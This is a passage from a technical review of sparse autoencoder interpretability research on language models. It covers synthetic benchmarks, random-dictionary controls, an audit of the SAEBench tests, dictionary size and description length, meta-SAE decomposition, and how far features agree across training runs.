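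Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is too easy, because its features appear independently of one another, unlike those in real networks. This argument has some force. TopK scored 99.9% when the directions were equally common, so an SAE could find them, and crowding alone doesn't explain why the other designs failed. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this.

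### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations that look more like a language model's, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time. By the same calculation as before, the interference is about 0.2 of a typical feature's strength, similar to the Gemma example.

Of the features, 10,880 form a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one broad feature at the top, four narrower ones below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A narrow feature can be present only when the broader one above it is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features under the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. The remaining 5,504 features are outside the trees, and weak random correlations link features throughout the set.

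The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for real models probably have too few as well. Even a perfect dictionary of this size would therefore have a separate latent for only a quarter of the features.

The benchmark has two main measures of recovery. The matching score pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average. If three latents had similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 with their paired features, the score would be 0.7. Because no two latents can share a feature, ten copies of one latent can't all get credit for matching it. The F1 measure takes the feature closest in direction to each latent and compares when the latent is active with when the feature is present. A latent with the right direction but a badly chosen threshold would do well on the matching score and poorly on F1.

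Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, while its recovery got worse. They concluded that matching pursuit had used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations more closely, without learning the features.

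Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. A probe and a JumpReLU latent both compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so an SAE's encoder could have detected these features much more accurately. Training without labels didn't produce the right weights.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on this benchmark's data and got a different ranking. Matryoshka came last, with an average similarity of 0.31 between each feature and its nearest latent when 20 latents were active, and 0.38 when 100 were. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test, came first with 0.64 and 0.83. Here, designs with higher explained variance also tended to recover features better. The two groups used different formulas for recovery and different numbers of active latents, and Matryoshka SAEs had many dead latents at the sparser settings. It is unclear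 which difference matters most. Whether explained variance helps to choose between designs seems to depend on which designs are compared.

All these features are straight directions by construction, which is what SAEs are meant for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A design that fails it is unlikely to work on a language model, and one that passes may still fail if the model's features take other forms.

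### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues made three kinds of control by restricting what the encoder or decoder could learn. In the frozen-decoder control, the directions are random and fixed while the encoder learns to use them. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder weights are random and fixed, so each latent responds to an arbitrary pattern, and training adjusts only its threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen control, each direction can move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

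The soft-frozen control was prompted by how little directions moved early in training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

Each control is a null test. If a score measures how well an SAE has learned the model's features, it should fall sharply when the SAE can't learn the directions or the activation rules.

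The researchers compared the controls with trained SAEs on reconstruction, naming, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. A version with five latents tests combined coverage. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For instance, the researchers replace some of the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

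The table shows scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and 160 active per token, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

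Korznikov and colleagues report that the controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for naming, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best control for each test, and no single control came close to the trained SAE on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing.

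The researchers compared a trained SAE with a control 30 times, across two places in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing, so "match" is also too strong a word for many of them. Still, the controls did surprisingly well. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.50, the frozen encoder kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

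The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds, because training can partially align its directions with real features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of lining up with any particular feature, because a 37-degree region around each starting point covers almost none of a 2,304-dimensional space. But a vector at the 0.8 limit can consist of 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Its encoder is unrestricted, so it can learn to respond to that feature. The soft-frozen results therefore show that a dictionary can score well without matching any feature closely, but not that it can score well without learning.

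Tighter limits provide better evidence. A minimum similarity of 0.95 limits the learned part to about 0.3. At that setting, explained variance fell to 0.69, but one-latent probing still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68.

### SAEs trained on random models

Another null test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on its activations in the usual way. The random models couldn't predict text and had no learned features for the SAEs to find.

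In the largest model, the naming scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with each token's starting vector replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared. Naming scores then fell to about chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably better than the random ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference with a one-layer model in 2023.

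Random models can produce well-named latents because they still preserve information about their input. A random model turns the word "stop" into a vector that differs from the vectors for other words, and its later layers don't erase the difference. An SAE can learn a latent for that vector, and "the word stop" will be an accurate name for it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured whether each latent's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. In the trained model, activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents were mostly active on one or a few tokens in every layer. The researchers conclude that a high average naming score can't show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, though they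 don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) supports this, reporting that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could also get high naming scores. Retraining the SAEs from different random starting points may offer another way to tell the models apart, since few of the random model's latents came back, whereas about half of the trained model's reappeared in nearly every run. For chess, where the test doesn't use names, the comparison with a random model had already shown a large gap in how well latents detected the positions of pieces.

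### An audit of SAEBench

Many researchers use *SAEBench* to decide whether a new SAE design is an improvement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench tests in three ways. Chanin reran each test on the same SAE to see how much the score changed by chance, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and compared scores with the truth for 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data. The naming and causal editing tests need real language, so they could not be included in the last comparison.

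Two tests did badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes for several related classes, such as four professions. It then switches off the latents that most affect one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on misleading data, such as data in which everyone in one profession is a man and everyone in another is a woman. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the probe's accuracy improves on balanced data.

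With the usual ten latents switched off, TPP scores averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between reruns on the same SAE. The scores had essentially no correlation with the SynthSAEBench matching score (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.42 when the test used only rare features that the dictionary was too short to include, which is the opposite of what should happen with a good test. With 50 or more latents switched off, scores fell during training for all four SAEs that Chanin followed most closely, as if training made them worse.

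SCR looked better at the usual setting, where its correlation with the matching score was 0.65. But on other versions of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. A perfect dictionary, built directly from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

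The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between reruns and improved steadily as SAEs trained. When Chanin compared four deliberately different SAEs, their scores differed by five to seven times as much as the random movement between checkpoints, compared with 1.8 times for naming. Using many datasets makes the average depend less on the quirks of any one, and this version also chooses each classifier's settings using held-out data.

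The comparison with the true features generally supports sparse probing, though it used artificial tasks instead of the 113 datasets. Some tasks involved detecting a single feature, and others a combination. Probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the matching score for features the dictionary could be expected to contain and for combinations that included one of them. The correlations were low or negative for features the dictionary was too small to contain. Near the top of its scale, however, the test doesn't reliably distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. With 16 latents per classifier, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

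This noise also affects comparisons with the random controls. Chanin estimates that two single runs of one-latent probing on five datasets must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 on the five-dataset test. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test might still miss a real difference that small. With 113 datasets, the threshold is about 0.004, so running the frozen controls on the larger set would show whether the gap is real.

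Even the larger set has limits. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times. Only 7 of the 34 scores differed between the designs by clearly more than chance would explain. Of those seven, four measured reconstruction, two came from the 113-dataset test, and one came from causal editing.

### What a score can show

Chanin also ran all six tests on two deliberately damaged versions of a 16,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. In the shuffled version, each latent kept its rule for when it activates but got another latent's direction. The random version had random weights, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same.

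| Test | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents, a few datasets | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, five latents, 113 datasets | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Naming | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| TPP | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCR | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All six scores fell when the weights were random. The drop in five-latent probing, from 0.86 to 0.74, nearly matches the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 that Korznikov and colleagues found with a frozen encoder. Both experiments therefore indicate that probing can detect a random encoder, although a score of 0.74 might look respectable to someone who assumed a random dictionary would score 0.50. The naming score of 0.69 is slightly below the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

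Naming and probing can't detect wrong directions, because they use only the latents' activity. Shuffling the directions cut the causal editing score by more than half, so that test can detect them. But a dictionary whose decoder was frozen at random directions still scored 0.55 on a similar test, because its encoder had learned to work with them. A good editing score therefore shows that a dictionary's encoder and decoder fit together, but is weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own.

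TPP and SCR fell to zero for both damaged dictionaries, even though they were the least reliable tests in the audit. A test can distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one and still be useless for choosing between two that work. The TPP result is also uncertain, because the original dictionary's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

Swapping names is a promising way to make naming tests stricter. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to examine predictions about clinical trials, scored latents on passages written to fit a different latent's name. Latents should fail this test, and SAE latents passed only 2 to 4% of the time. Neurons and random directions passed 36 to 66% of the time because they were active on almost any text. A test that used only the right names would have given them credit for this activity.

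Scores can still be useful for some purposes even if random dictionaries also achieve them. A latent that responds to "stop" in a random model detects the word as well as one from a trained model, so a person could filter text with either. High naming and probing scores are relevant to such filtering, but they don't show that the model itself uses the concept.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen controls alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap for each test separately. In their results, a probing score of 0.72 looks less impressive when compared with a control, because it is 0.22 above guessing but only 0.03 above the score of a dictionary of random directions.

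## How large should a dictionary be, and how much should its entries combine?

A dictionary's size affects both what its latents stand for and how much of an activation they leave out. A large dictionary can have a latent just for red squares, while a small one has to represent a red square by activating "red" and "square" together. This difference matters most for rare concepts, which get their own latents only in very large dictionaries, according to Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule. But if a rare concept's parts are common, a much smaller dictionary might represent it by combining a few latents.

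### Ten colors and ten shapes

Suppose each text mentions one object with one of ten colors and one of ten shapes, and the model represents the object by adding a color direction to a shape direction. One dictionary has an entry for each combination of color and shape, and activates one entry per text. Another has a separate entry for each color and each shape, and activates two per text.

| | Joint entries | Separate colors and shapes |
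|---|---|---|
| Entries in the dictionary | 100 | 20 |
| Entries active per object | 1 | 2 |
| Bits needed to name the active entries | log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 | 2 · log₂ 20 ≈ 8.6 |
| Entries to add for an eleventh color | 10 | 1 |
| Total entries if objects also have one of ten sizes | 1,000 | 30 |
| Can describe a pair that was absent from training | No | Yes |

Naming one of N equally likely entries takes log₂ N bits (yes-or-no answers). The separate entries need 2 more bits per object than the joint dictionary, but only because this code can also describe impossible objects, such as one that is both red and blue all over. A code that always gave the color first and the shape second would need log₂ 10 + log₂ 10, or 6.6 bits, the same as the joint dictionary.

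If the training data contained no purple hexagons, the separate dictionary could still learn "purple" from other purple objects and "hexagon" from other hexagons, then activate both for a purple hexagon. The joint dictionary would have no suitable entry. Adding "purple square" to "red hexagon" would also bring in a square and the color red, and an SAE can't subtract them because its strengths are never negative. But the separate dictionary needs varied data. If every purple object were a star and every star were purple, an SAE couldn't separate the color from the shape in the activation.

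Which dictionary has better single-latent coverage depends on the list of concepts. The joint dictionary has a latent for "red square", but detecting "red" requires checking whether any of ten latents is active. The separate dictionary has a latent for "red" but needs two latents together to detect "red square".

### Why training favors specific entries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of this example to explain why a large SAE may learn joint entries. With three colors and three shapes, six latents are enough, one for each color and shape, but two must be active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, the SAE can activate only one.

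The L1 penalty favors combining concepts that occur together, such as "red" and "square", into one latent. Suppose the "red" and "square" directions are perpendicular and each is present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A joint latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Combining them also reduces a penalty on the number of active latents from 2λ to λ, and lets a TopK SAE activate another latent in the freed slot.

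In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) works out where this pressure leads when the dictionary has no size limit. In an idealised version of the L1 problem, with the best possible strengths for every activation, one of the best solutions gives each activation in the data its own latent. Activations that lie in the same direction from the constant vector b can share a latent, so the splitting stops only when every such direction has one.

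Dorrell also shows that the idealised solution can't keep a "dog" latent alongside a "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is. The SAE can always lower its loss by making the two mutually exclusive, so that the "dog" latent is active only for dogs that aren't labradors. If a large dictionary has no clean "dog" latent, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general feature for dogs.

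### The shortest description

A limit on size pushes in the other direction, since 20 latents can't represent 100 pairs separately. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to balance the two pressures. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to state which latents are active and how strongly. The description length, in bits, is at most about

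DL ≈ L0 · (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the average number of active latents, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to name. The minimum-description-length criterion is to fix an acceptable error, train SAEs of many sizes that meet it, and choose the one with the shortest description. The decoder's own length hardly matters, because the sender transmits it only once.

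Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with an existing dictionary for GPT-2, which has 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token. With 7 bits for each strength and 14.6 to name each latent, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Naming one of those would take 1,999 bits, so the description length would be 7 + 1,999, or 2,006 bits. The published figure is 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, apparently because the calculation multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The existing dictionary still has the shortest description, but it beats the extreme one by 601 bits rather than 12,588. The comparison also favors the existing dictionary because it reproduced only 93% of the variance, while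 the alternatives reproduced all of it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues used the criterion to choose a dictionary size only for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, not to select the figure of 25,000 latents. The SAEs they compared all had about the same error. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned dots and fragments, while large ones with few active latents learned nearly whole digits, much like the training images. An intermediate-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. For language models, the work offers a method but doesn't recommend a size.

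### When a pair should have its own entry

The criterion can also favor a joint entry. Let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p is present:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose 10% of objects are red and 10% are square. Describing them with one latent for each property takes H(0.1) + H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per object. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with three latents that are never active together: "red but not square", "square but not red" and "red square". If a fraction q of objects are red squares, the three latents take 2·H(0.1 − q) + H(q) bits per object.

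| Share of objects that are red squares | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (expected by chance) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 2.5% | 0.938 bits | 0.937 bits |
| 5% | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

The joint latent is worth having once red squares make up about 2.5% of objects, which is when a quarter of red objects are square. A criterion based only on the number of active latents would justify adding it however rare red squares were, because fewer latents are always active on average with three latents in the dictionary.

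The joint latent makes the "red" latent a worse detector. At the 2.5% threshold, "red" would be inactive on a quarter of red objects, so its recall would be 75%. This is the same problem as feature absorption, and here it comes from choosing the shortest description.

A different code can avoid the problem in some cases. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" take 0.896 bits per text. If the sender reports "bird" only when "animal" is active, the description takes 0.884 bits, and "animal" stays active on birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the second description is always shorter for such a pair, although it activates more latents. The best entries therefore depend on what the code lets the sender leave out. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the criterion to vision models and compares ordinary SAEs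 with dictionaries whose directions come in blocks. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

A short description doesn't prove that the model itself uses the same parts, and people may not be able to read the parts separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second requirement: the combined meaning of several active latents should be the sum of their separate meanings. Otherwise a reader would have to learn what each combination means. Bolik and colleagues found that "shovel" latents can become inactive on "yellow shovel", which suggests that real dictionaries don't fully meet this requirement.

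### Composition and superposition

A similar choice applies to how the model stores information. The informal note *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two ideas that people often group under that name. Composition means describing an object with several independent features, such as "green" and "square", while superposition means representing more features than there are neurons.

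Representing combinations of features and representing many unrelated objects both use up a network's activity patterns. For example, four neurons that can each be on or off have 16 patterns. A network could use these for the 16 combinations of four features that occur independently, or for 16 unrelated objects if only one is present at a time. It can't do both, because either use takes up every pattern.

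Composition and superposition can exist together as a compromise when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. SAEs also assume this sparsity. If the ten colors and ten shapes could occur in any combination, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. Only 100 of these have exactly one color and one shape, and the unused ones leave room for superposition.

Olah associates composition, rather than superposition, with generalizing to new combinations. If a later layer has learned how to respond to the "green" direction, it can respond the same way to the first green hexagon it receives. If every colored shape has its own unrelated pattern, what the layer has learned about green squares doesn't help with green hexagons.

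Joint features can distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square, whereas separate features for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" would all be active in both cases. Joint features also allow a neuron in the next layer to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum of separate color and shape features can do this, because the two wanted objects always have the same total score as the two unwanted ones.

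A model that uses composition must therefore record which color belongs to which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses vectors that act as labels for this purpose. A dictionary might list these labels as latents, even though they don't represent any property of the text.

The dictionary may also combine its entries less than the model does. If the model represents a red square as "red" plus "square", their sum is also a direction, and the L1 penalty encourages the SAE to list it as a single entry. Linear probes can mislead in the opposite way. Olah points out that a probe could detect "red" in a model with only joint features by adding up all the features that include red. To find out which features the model uses, researchers need to test how the model behaves on new combinations.

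### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries add information or only divide the same information more finely. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

If the smaller SAE lacks something that a latent in the larger one captures, adding that latent lowers the smaller SAE's error. Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. If the smaller SAE already has a similar latent, adding another counts the same thing twice and raises the error, so the new latent has to replace the old one. They call these new latents reconstruction latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

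By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, or 43%, were novel compared with the smallest. Only 6% were novel in a comparison between SAEs of equal size, so most of the 657 reflect the difference in size. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smallest SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference.

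One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and the latents closest to it in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 where this latent was active and by 0.48 elsewhere. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something specific about the phrase.

Replacing groups of old latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some replacements were similar to several old latents, as a "blue square" latent would be to both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can therefore both fill gaps and combine existing entries. The method also worked with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but it needed a lower similarity threshold of 0.4, so the boundary between novel and reconstruction latents isn't fixed.

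### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues then looked for combinations inside individual latents. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 Small latents instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into several meta-latents, including ones for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for Android combined mobile phones and operating systems with Californian cities.

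The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To test whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the names of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled latents in an SAE of similar size trained on activations. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest counterparts from that SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder reduced its accuracy only slightly.

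Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic, meaning they can be divided into more basic parts. The evidence clearly shows that many directions share interpretable components, but it is less clear whether those components are more basic.

The 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE didn't explain may include what makes Einstein different from other scientists. The listed parts would fit Johann Encke, a German astronomer, almost as well. The multiple-choice test couldn't detect this problem because its wrong answers were random latents, so "sports" alone would usually be enough to pick out rugby. There are also more than a trillion ways to choose four meta-latents from 2,304, so each of the 49,152 latents could easily have a different set even if the sets didn't capture the latents' full meanings.

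We can't tell which entries are basic by comparing their directions. If "Einstein" is close to a sum that includes "scientist", then "scientist" may also be close to an average of Einstein, Curie and many others. Peng and colleagues treat latents in small dictionaries as combinations of more basic latents found in larger ones. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for these.

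Their argument resembles the one about red squares. Someone with a very small vocabulary who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree by itself would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". If trees and sidewalks often appear apart, a separate word for each is better.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. On average, single latents detected categories of places, species and spellings best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents, whether the categories were broad or narrow. This is hard to explain if large dictionaries mostly replace broad entries with combinations.

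The number of active latents may explain part of the disagreement. In Peng and colleagues' tests, detection of words beginning with "a" got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had only 35 to 44 active latents at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues increased the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. Having so few active latents may therefore have caused the larger GPT-2 SAEs to combine features. The models differ too, so this explanation needs a test on GPT-2.

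In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to prevent such combinations by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalising latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the times at which latents were active became 7.5% less correlated. The average naming score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the damage to the model's loss rose from 2.5% to 3.1%. One latent for the word "too", with a naming score of 0.73, was replaced by separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.68 and 0.17. Making latents harder to decompose can therefore make them more specific instead of producing a small set of reusable parts. Levinson also notes that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry even if it can be decomposed.

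### Choosing a size for a task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) did this for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). They taught four models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. Their selectivity score is the increase in loss on that author divided by the increase on the others.

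| Model | Selectivity with 4K latents | Selectivity with 64K latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

In Llama, larger dictionaries separated the authors better. With the smallest dictionary, 94% of the latents active on either the chosen author or the others were active on both. That share fell to 33% with the largest dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, it stayed at about 96%. Hatua and colleagues used the same L1 penalty and other training settings for all sizes, which doesn't guarantee the same number of active latents, so size may not be the only cause. Specific entries are also especially useful for this task, since the aim is to affect only one author. Someone looking for general concepts might prefer a smaller dictionary.

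### How few words can define the rest?

Natural language suggests that a small vocabulary can express many concepts by combining words. English doesn't need a single word for *Schadenfreude*, because "glee at another's misfortune" explains it. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) calculated the smallest number of words a person must already know to learn all the others from their definitions.

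They treated each of four English dictionaries as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps define. A reader who knows all the words in a definition can learn the word it defines, then use that word to learn others. But some definitions are circular. If a dictionary explains "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", the reader must already know one of them. The smallest set of words from which a reader can learn all the others therefore contains at least one word from every circle.

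In the Cambridge dictionary, 373 of the 25,132 words were enough to define all the others, and in Merriam-Webster, 1,396 of 91,388 were enough. The share was between 1.3% and 1.5% in all four dictionaries, although the sets found for the two largest were only close to the smallest possible. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different smallest sets, so being in one of them doesn't make a word more basic than the words outside it.

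The comparison with latents is limited because definitions do more than add up words. In their calculation, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, grammar and function words such as "if" and "not". A reader needs these to understand a definition, whereas the decoder only adds directions. Definitions also build on one another. Some words in Merriam-Webster were 14 steps from the central group of about 11,000 words that can define all the others. An SAE has only one step, so it would have to represent the whole chain as a single short sum. A combination of latents also has to detect the concept in new text, while a definition only has to give a person the right idea.

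People use tens of thousands of words rather than 373 because a word like "Tuesday" saves time whenever they need it. Similarly, a joint latent for a common pair shortens the description.

Researchers would need more than high combined coverage to show that a small set of latents generates most of a model's concepts, even if they limited the number of latents and compared the results with a random dictionary. They should include some test concepts whose parts never appeared together in the SAE's training data, like the purple hexagon, and choose the latents for those concepts from the parts alone. The number of latents needed should also grow slowly as the list of concepts gets longer. If 10,000 concepts needed 2,000 latents and 100,000 concepts needed 20,000, the dictionary would be growing as fast as the list.

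The combinations would also have to work in place of the original latents inside the model. Researchers could replace the "Einstein" latent's contribution to an activation with the sum of its supposed parts, then ask the model who developed general relativity. If it could no longer answer, or named another German scientist, the parts would have left out something the model uses.

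## Do different training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training with random weights. If a second run on the same activations produces a different dictionary, a coverage score describes only one run. Suppose two runs each had a latent for 19 of the 32 London boroughs, roughly the share that Templeton and colleagues found in their largest dictionary. If each set of 19 were random, the two sets would share only about 11 boroughs and together cover about 27. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that when runs produce different features, researchers have to name and study the latents again after each run.

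### Runs that differ only in their random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so the 12th latent in one dictionary may correspond to the 9,000th in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent a different partner and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and the similarity was at least 0.7 in both pairings. Only 42% of the latents met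 this standard. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

Even after Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. Some latents must therefore recur in most runs, while others almost never do.

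Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.87 on the detection test. This latent's similarity to its partner in the second run was only 0.10, so someone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed it. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better names.

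Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Pythia, possibly because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, or the matching rule doesn't use the encoder.

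Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in the names of 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were rarely active, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off the stable ones.

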